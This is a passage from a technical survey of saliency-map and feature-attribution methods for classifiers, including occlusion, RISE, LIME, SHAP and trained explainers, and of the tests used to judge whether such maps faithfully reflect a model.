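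For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Gong and colleagues traced the influence of the image in two steps, by multiplying the attention from image to reasoning by the attention from reasoning to answer. They then trained the model by rewarding it whenever its map fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant part of the image. In the larger, 7-billion-parameter version, the share of the map inside the boxes rose from 19% to 30%, and accuracy on questions about charts rose from 84.0% to 88.2%, though ordinary training on worked examples had already brought it to 87.2%. Gong and colleagues describe this as making the reasoning more faithful. However, agreement with human boxes measures whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful. The reward might teach the model to use the right part of the image, or only to route its attention through that part.

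*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) compared saliency maps for transformers that classify images, using far more data. It explained the top prediction for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the average probability of the predicted class as pixels were removed or restored in the order given by the map. The times are for computing one map on one graphics card.

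| Method | Removing pixels (lower is better) | Restoring pixels (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1857 | 0.5544 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.1666 | 0.5666 | 0.006 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.547 |

LeGrad, a 2025 method, uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights as its signal. It is faster and better than Integrated Gradients on these measures. Grad-CAM, which suited convolutional networks, comes last by a wide margin.

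Schinagl and colleagues propose AHA, which trains a second network, the explainer, to draw the map in a single forward pass. They trained it to do well on the two measures in the table, so its lead on them is expected, though they report that it also does well on measures it was not trained for. Each new classifier needs a newly trained explainer. When the explainer could rank single pixels, it risked finding fine patterns whose removal disrupts the classifier for reasons unrelated to the object, so they made it rank whole regions instead. Its maps follow the outlines of objects much more closely than the other methods' maps do. However, part of the explainer is a large vision model that was trained to represent images before it was used with the classifier, so some of those outlines may reflect what that model learned about objects rather than what the classifier used.

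## Saliency maps computed by hiding parts of the input

One way to find out which parts of a photograph affect a network's score is to hide a part, run the network again and see how far the score falls. Most methods of this kind need only the model's outputs, not its weights, so they work on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a model that a company offers only as an online service. But they take more computation, because each altered copy of the input requires another run of the model (a *model call*). The user also has to choose what to put in place of the hidden part.

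### Occlusion

The simplest version is *occlusion*. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether their network recognised the object in a photograph or guessed it from the surroundings. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution of a region R is the fall in the score f:

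attribution of R = f(x) − f(x with R hidden)

When a square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore does not reliably show what determines the output.

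The number of model calls depends on the size of the square and how far it moves at each step. A 64 × 64 pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 × 21 positions on a 224 × 224 pixel image, so it requires 441 calls.

Occlusion fails when an image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose either of two patches is enough for the model to recognize the class. The score is then max(a, b), where a and b are each 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Hiding either patch alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both an attribution of zero, even though hiding both would lower the score to 0. Hiding regions in pairs would reveal this, but 100 regions form 4,950 pairs, and pairs would still miss evidence that appears three times. The other methods therefore hide many regions at once.

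### Random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides random parts of the image thousands of times. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the copies in which that pixel is visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, estimate it from N random masks Mᵢ, which are 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is black:

importance(pixel) = (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ f(x × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(pixel)

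E[M] is the average value of a mask, which was ½ in their experiments. To make each mask, they drew a grid of 7 × 7 random cells, enlarged it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and cropped it at a random offset. They avoided switching single pixels on and off because scattered changes can disturb a network's output in arbitrary ways and because there would be an enormous number of possible masks. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper network.

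One map by Petsiuk and colleagues showed that ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep because of the one black sheep. They suggest that black sheep were rare in the training data. They also report that the maps can be noisy, especially when objects differ in size, because a few thousand masks are a small sample.

Only the differences between pixels in a RISE map are informative, because a pixel with no influence still gets a value above zero. In the two-patch example, patches a and b each get 1, since the score is 1 whenever either is visible. A patch of empty background gets 0.75, because a or b is visible in three quarters of the copies that show it.

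### The smallest mask that changes the score

Random masks spend most of their calls on uninformative combinations. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single good mask instead. Their mask m has a value between 0 (fully deleted) and 1 (untouched) for each pixel, and they look for the smallest deletion that destroys the score:

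minimise over m: λ × Σ (1 − m) + f(x altered by m)

The first term, weighted by λ, penalises the deleted area. The reverse version searches for the smallest area that preserves the score. Both versions take about 300 steps of gradient descent, each with a forward and a backward pass. They need far fewer runs than RISE but, unlike the other methods here, require access to the network's gradients.

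A direct search for a mask also finds the network's weaknesses. For a photograph of a cup, the mask contained structured swirls along the rim, and in another picture it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Both masks stopped the network from recognising the object without showing what the network normally relies on. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi randomly shift the mask by a few pixels during the search, penalise jagged masks and produce the mask by enlarging a coarse grid of 28 × 28 cells.

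With these restrictions, the method revealed a probable shortcut. For a picture that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and deleting the spoon by hand lowered the score more than deleting the jar. On inspection, the training pictures for this class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

The result depends on λ, which has no obviously correct value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaces λ with a fixed mask area. For each area, the search finds the mask that gives the highest score, and the explanation is the smallest of these masks whose score reaches a chosen threshold. In one example, keeping only about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image did.

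### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a weighted sum that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Divide the image into *superpixels*, which are patches of similar pixels, or a text into words.
2. Make N copies, each with a random selection of these parts hidden.
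3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original x, so that copies with little hidden count most.
5. Fit a weighted sum g to the scores by minimising Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², and limit g to a small number of parts.

The coefficients of g are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies, which took about ten minutes per image for Inception, a large network at the time. The typical number for images is now 1,000.

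In the best-known example from the LIME paper, a program sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that its decision on one post depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class, and the program had learned to use this pattern as a shortcut, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

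LIME's explanations are limited by the parts it divides the input into and by the weighted sum it fits to them. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, no selection of superpixels explains that. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, the weighted sum will fit poorly, though the size of the remaining error gives some indication of this.

The attributions also depend on the width σ. In the two-patch example, if LIME uses all four possible copies and each hidden patch multiplies a copy's weight by p, the fit gives each patch p/(1 + p). This is 0.5 if all copies count equally, 0.33 if each hidden patch halves the weight, and 0.09 if it cuts the weight to a tenth. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the attributions approach the zeros that occlusion gives. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is particularly hard to choose when there are many features.

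Two runs on the same input can also give different explanations because the copies are random. With only four random copies of the two-patch image, nearly a third of runs would include no copy with both patches hidden. In those runs, all the scores would be 1 and both attributions would be zero, while other runs would give nonzero attributions. Real runs use many more copies, but these still cover only a small fraction of the about 10¹⁵ combinations of 50 hidden or visible superpixels.

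Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies have little weight, but later researchers disagreed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated several sources of uncertainty in LIME, and according to *Green LIME* (2025), instability is the most frequent criticism of it. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical only because each run uses the same random sample. Running LIME several times and comparing the rankings is a better check. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this by averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. The repeated runs multiply the number of model calls. S-LIME, one of the variants in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), instead estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs.

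### SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the joint winnings of a game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are visible. With d features in all, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

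where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to the score when S is already visible. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the two-patch example there are two orders. Whichever patch comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee gave 52 people a similar puzzle. Three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they win $5, which is $1 for each question the best scorer got right. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men split the $4 that either could have won and the first gets the remaining dollar. The way people divided the money agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This is evidence that SHAP is plausible, but not that it is faithful to any particular model.

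The stronger argument for SHAP is a theorem that, among explanations that are weighted sums over visible features, only the Shapley values have three properties: they satisfy completeness relative to a baseline input with no features visible; a missing feature gets an attribution of zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's attribution doesn't fall. However, the theorem assumes v is given and doesn't specify how to compute a score with features missing.

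An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of features. For 20 features, that means 2²⁰, or about a million, scores. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible for more features than that. Averaging over randomly chosen orders of the features gives an estimate that needs fewer model calls. It takes one call per feature for each order, so 50 orders of 20 features take about 1,000 calls. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

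*Kernel SHAP* estimates the values with a regression like LIME's, but with other weights. A copy with k of its d features visible gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With four features, the weights for one, two and three visible features are ¼, ⅛ and ¼. A copy that shows a single feature thus counts as much as one that hides a single feature, whereas LIME gives it less weight. The formula is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, which forces the fit to be exact there. Lundberg and Lee needed fewer calls with this method than with random orders for the same accuracy, but still used 50,000 copies to explain small images of handwritten digits.

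The table compares the methods' attributions of a and b on the two-patch image and on a variant in which the class requires both patches, so that the score is min(a, b).

| Method | Either patch suffices | Both patches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| RISE | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Smallest deletion | hides both | hides one |
| Smallest preserved area | keeps one | keeps both |
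| LIME (each hidden patch halves the weight) | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When the class needs both patches, occlusion's attributions add up to 2, twice the score. SHAP's attributions always add up correctly, but they are the same in both columns, so they don't distinguish "or" rules from "and" rules, an ambiguity that Fernández-Loría and colleagues found. In RISE's maps, patch and background differ by 0.25 in both cases, so the two maps look alike once software has scaled them to the full brightness range.

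### What to put in place of the hidden part

An ordinary network can't process an input with parts missing, so the hidden parts have to be replaced with other values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove features. Some use zeros, a default value or a blur, and others average the score over replacement values drawn from the data or from a generative model.

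The replacement, like the baseline in Integrated Gradients, determines what the input is compared with. For the toy lender's refused applicant, income counted as +3 against an income of zero and as −1 against the average applicant's. We could also compare her with applicants who owe as much as she does. Suppose people with her debt of 5 earn 50 on average, because banks lend more to the well paid. Replacing her income of 30 with 50 raises her score from −1 to 1, so her income counts as −2.

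*Marginal* draws take values from all applicants, while *conditional* draws take them only from applicants who share her visible features. Marginal draws can pair one person's income with another's debt in combinations that never occur. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional draws are consistent with the axioms of probability. Lundberg and Lee also define SHAP with conditional draws, but their practical versions assume that features are independent, which makes conditional draws the same as marginal ones.

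Conditional draws, however, can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model uses income and ignores job title, but job title reveals income exactly. Either feature alone then determines the expected score, just as either patch did, so SHAP gives each half the credit. With marginal draws, job title would get none. The even split fairly describes the information in the case, but a developer who wants to know what the model computes would wrongly conclude that it uses job titles.

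The usual problem with images is that the altered copies look unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it produced fewer artefacts than noise or a constant colour. But blurring a small region removes little information, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

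Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how serious the effect can be in medicine. Their network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in full view, its answer changed to "healthy". Across many scans, masking shifted the predictions systematically towards "healthy". An attribution method would then credit the irrelevant patches with evidence for a tumour. (The same gap between real and altered inputs allows a dishonest developer to deceive LIME and SHAP.)

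The remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs with a matrix and a constant for each class, six numbers in all for a model with two classes. MCal fits these numbers so that the prediction for a masked copy matches the prediction for the intact input. On brain scans, the correction made LIME and SHAP better at picking out features that are enough on their own to produce the original prediction. It also takes far less computation than retraining the network on masked images. However, if the intact scan is classified as "tumour", the target remains "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour. The resulting map also describes the corrected model rather than the one the hospital uses.

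The alternative is to make the altered copies realistic. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) applied LIME to a photograph of a sticking plaster, filling the hidden parts with each of eight fixed colours. None of the resulting maps ranked the plaster first. A fixed colour fails if it resembles the hidden object or if the outline of the patch reveals the object. When they instead filled the gaps with LaMa, a network that fills in missing parts of images, the plaster ranked first. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, LaMa's copies scored 6.7, while copies filled with average colours, LIME's default, scored 30.5. An older inpainting network scored 56.5, so using a generative model does not guarantee realism.

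A good inpainting network can also restore what it was supposed to remove. When the mask left a thin rim of some rose hips visible, LaMa filled the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues widened the masks by a few pixels, after which the classifier's confidence fell as expected. A saliency map made this way shows how the classifier's score would change if the inpainting network's output replaced the hidden part, so the map depends on both networks. The filled-in images are similar to the generated images that serve as counterfactual explanations.

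### Faster maps

Transformers accept a varying number of tokens, so patches can simply be left out. TIS does this, and in a comparison by Schinagl and colleagues it took 1.17 seconds per map, while a method that searches for the best order in which to hide each image's patches took 13.6 seconds. Their trained explainer, AHA, is about 70 times as fast as TIS. Without refinement, AHA did slightly better than TIS when pixels were removed (TIS scored 0.142) and worse when they were restored (TIS scored 0.638).

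*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to text. It computes careful Shapley estimates for a set of training texts, then trains a language model to predict them from the words alone. Explaining a new text then takes one pass through the language model and no calls to the classifier. The language model can at best reproduce the estimates it was trained on, including their errors.

AHA does not learn from another method's maps, but training it requires the classifier's gradients and a representative set of images, which outsiders often lack. Training also involves replacing pixels, and Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that their quality measures are sensitive to what the pixels are replaced with. A trained explainer therefore still depends on a choice of replacement, and its user cannot change that choice without retraining it.

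## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

Different methods often give different maps for the same output. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the features in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. There is usually no known correct map to compare them with. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that nobody who already knew which features a model relies on would have any use for an estimate.

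Looking at a saliency map is not enough to tell whether it reflects the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks places where the brightness changes abruptly. The edge detector uses neither the network nor its training data, yet its output closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a map therefore can't tell whether it came from the network or just from the photograph. To find out, researchers change the network, the input or the training data and measure what happens.

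### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a model changes, an explanation of it should change too. In their *model randomisation test*, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared an image's new saliency map with the original after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in all the others.

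In the *label randomisation test*, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map contains no information about how images relate to labels. In their example of CT scans, a map that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses can't explain what in a scan points to the diagnosis.

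The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the model randomisation test, their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised.

The result for Integrated Gradients was harder to interpret. The bird in one photograph remained recognisable in the map after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they compared absolute values, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

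The maps for the trained and random networks can look alike because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black, so this difference is the pixel's brightness, and consider four pixels of a handwritten digit, two from the black background (brightness 0) and two from the white stroke (brightness 1). If their gradients are 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.6 in the trained network and −0.3, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.9 in the random one, multiplying by brightness gives 0, 0, 0.8 and −0.6 for the trained network and 0, 0, −0.5 and 0.9 for the random one. If the software displays absolute values, both maps show only the stroke, even though each stroke pixel's value has the opposite sign in the random network.

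### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. Faithful maps of the trained and random networks would then look alike, and the similarity would not be evidence against the method.

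Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. In a third, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on all these tasks. Its maps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for random networks and marked the relevant part of the image. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient. Their evidence, which consists of example images, shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. On ordinary photographs,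 however, it still produces much the same map for a trained network as for an untrained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how the test measures similarity. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by their brightness, contrast and how far they vary together. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. A low value counts as a good result, so a method that drew a new random picture every time would get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their success on the test.

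Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can, and the lake should stay dark in the map. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the old ones, and the map hardly changed. Here, the similar maps correctly reflected similar models.

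Binder and colleagues then tested the same methods by replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies, and the methods ranked quite differently than they had under randomisation. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which both do better than it in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on a model's weights, but they advise using the randomisation test only to decide whether a method passes, not to rank the methods that do.

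Deciding whether a map passes requires a threshold, however. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99, a value based on how people perceive differences between images. This threshold is so high that even a slight change is enough to pass.

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied four methods to three programs that locate objects in photographs, and scored by eye how much the maps changed under randomisation. All four methods scored 7 on one program and 5 on another. On the third, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. The study used only 15 detections, but one cause of the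 differences is certain. The program with the highest scores contains no ReLUs, and without them guided backpropagation is the same as the gradient.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Most other tests alter the input and leave the network unchanged. A *deletion curve* records the network's score as pixels are removed, from the highest attribution to the lowest. An *insertion curve* records the score as the pixels are added to an empty image in the same order. If the map gives the highest attributions to the pixels that matter most to the network, the score should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. Researchers summarise each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

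As an example, suppose a photograph of a dog has three parts, and a network gives these scores for "dog", which are invented:

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| head, body and legs | 1.0 |
| body and legs | 0.9 |
| head and body | 0.7 |
| head and legs | 0.6 |
| head | 0.6 |
| body | 0.1 |
| legs | 0.1 |
| none | 0 |

One map ranks the head first, then the body, then the legs. Another puts the body before the head. Their curves are as follows, with the area divided by the number of steps:

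| Ranking | Test | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, legs | deletion | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| body, head, legs | deletion | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| head, body, legs | insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| body, head, legs | insertion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.43 |

The deletion and insertion tests favour different maps, and both results are correct. The map that ranks the dog's body highest does better on deletion because removing the body harms recognition most, whereas the network can still recognise the dog without its head. The map that ranks the head highest does better on insertion because the network recognises the dog fairly well from the head alone.

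Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that such reversals can occur between any two of three standard criteria. *Sufficiency* is the fall in the score when only the selected features remain, and should be small. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall when the selected features are removed, and should be large. For the dog, selecting the head gives 0.4 and 0.1, while selecting the body gives 0.9 and 0.4, so each part wins once. The third criterion, *infidelity*, uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. For many alterations of the input, it compares the fall in the score that the attributions predict with the fall that occurs:

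infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

Shanklin and colleagues believe that these criteria conflict because "accurately represents the model" leaves several choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare and what counts as a good response to them. Whoever runs the test has to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

### Removing features and retraining

Deletion, like the maps made by hiding parts of the input, has the weakness that the altered images look like nothing in the training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

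Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means the method was better at finding the informative pixels. They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

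They then ran the test on three large collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting. These are the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Pixels removed according to | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
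| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages maps from noisy copies of the image, did not improve on them, and for the gradient and Integrated Gradients it did worse than a single map. The two successful methods also use noisy copies, but one squares the gradients before averaging them and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Squaring without noisy copies brought the basic methods only slightly above chance.

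Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. If the original network used a dog's head and ignored its equally informative body, a correct map would mark the head, but a network retrained without the head could learn to use the body instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct map would score poorly.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem: the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map is good enough to trace the outline of a dog, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. When they trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, it classified almost 80% of small photographs correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

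The ROAD test (RemOve And Debias) makes removed pixels harder to detect. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, ⅙ for each of the four direct ones and ¹⁄₁₂ for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. When removed pixels were instead filled with a fixed colour, eight saliency methods were ranked very differently depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. In a comparison of four methods, Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image did worst under one order and best under the other. ROAD's filling raised the correlation across the eight methods to 0.61. It also made retraining the model unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining agreed closely (correlations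 of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders). Skipping retraining cut computing time by about 99%.

The new filling did not remove every effect of shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels, neither of which uses information about the network. With 90% of each bird photograph removed, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% if they formed a single random block. Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps with a standard filter. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, often by a small amount. The shape of the removed regions may also explain part of the lead that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad had over other methods, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two tend to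 remove whole objects while the others remove scattered pixels.

### Data with a planted cause

Researchers can test a saliency method on cases constructed so that the true attributions are known. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a set of small tests of this kind. It argues that without true attributions, the usual measures show only how a method compares with its rivals, not how good it is.

Researchers can plant a cause in the data, as in Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. For the joined photographs, the espresso determines the label and the baboon is irrelevant, so a map that marks the baboon is wrong, provided that the network has learned the task. The networks for the digits and shapes were 99% accurate, so they are very unlikely to have relied on anything but the planted cause. The network for the joined photographs was only about 77% accurate, so other features may have influenced it.

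The answer key may also be less clear than it seems. When the bottom half of a digit is missing, the evidence is an empty black area. A method that multiplies gradients by pixel values scores that area as zero, so it would fail the test however well it follows the network elsewhere.

Alternatively, researchers can write the model themselves, as with the toy lender, so that they know exactly what it computes. They can then tell which features it ignores, but not how much credit the others deserve. In the two-patch example, occlusion and SHAP give different attributions, and knowing the formula isn't enough to choose between them.

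### Overlap with human annotations

Many studies compare maps with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the object. One common measure, the *pointing game*, counts how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the box. These measures are easy to compute and need no altered images. However, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain, the annotations record where the object is, not what the network used. Overlap therefore measures plausibility. For example, if a network recognises cows by the grass around them, an unfaithful map that marks the cow scores higher than a faithful map that marks the grass.

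Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also examined maps computed from a network's activations without its gradients. These maps hardly changed when the part of the network that assigns the class was random, so they can't explain the choice of class, even if they locate the object well.

Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared ordinary image classifiers with classifiers trained to place images of the same class close together in an internal space. They measured the faithfulness of the saliency maps separately from their overlap with human outlines. The second group's maps tended to be more faithful by the tests they used, but the overlap results were inconclusive, so measuring overlap alone would have missed the difference.

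### How the test design changes the verdict

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much a single test's results depend on its details. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and computed deletion curves for several methods using four ways of removing a patch. Three replace the patch with a uniform value: a black far darker than anything in the scans, an equally extreme white, or the lowest brightness in that scan. The fourth leaves the patch out of the transformer's attention calculation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

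| Method | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Patch left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention weights with gradients. With black patches, every method scores about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. From this test alone, one would conclude that none of the maps is useful. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches disturb the network so much that it hardly matters what they cover. When the researchers left the patches out instead, all four methods clearly beat the random order.

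Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout each lead in some comparisons, but the margins are well within the statistical uncertainty. If only the first 30% of the removed patches count, rollout is ahead by 0.110 to 0.117, which is also too small a difference to separate them. HiResCAM performs clearly worse, which is more surprising because it has a proof of faithfulness and Grad-CAM does not. However, the proof covers only certain convolutional networks, and this network is a transformer.

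Whether the maps were specific to a class made a larger difference. Grad-CAM draws a separate map for "malignant", while plain attention rollout gives the same map for all three classes. When patches were left out, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and rollout scored 0.413 (lower is better). Poolpol and colleagues then made a version of Grad-CAM that averages over the classes. It scored 0.475, worse than rollout and not far from the random order. Grad-CAM's advantage here therefore comes largely from making a separate map for each class.

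In one malignant scan shown in the paper, all the class-specific methods marked the lesion, so a doctor could not have predicted these differences by looking at the maps. The study covers only one task and one network, which classified 57% of the test scans correctly. A faithful map should show what influences even a poor classifier's outputs, but the methods may rank differently on a better classifier.

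Schinagl and colleagues averaged their results over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. This makes the results less dependent on any one replacement, but it can also hide changes in the ranking between replacements.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. This is right if the trained and random networks respond to different parts of the image, because one map can't then be faithful to both. The tester has to check that the networks differ in this way, and should keep the signs of the attributions when comparing them. Planted data provide another necessary condition, which is that a map meant to describe the model's computation must assign no importance to a feature the model does not use.

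A saliency map can reflect the model accurately without having a good deletion curve. In the two-patch example, occlusion correctly gives both patches a score of zero, the same as the background, so its ranking is arbitrary and its deletion curve may be poor.

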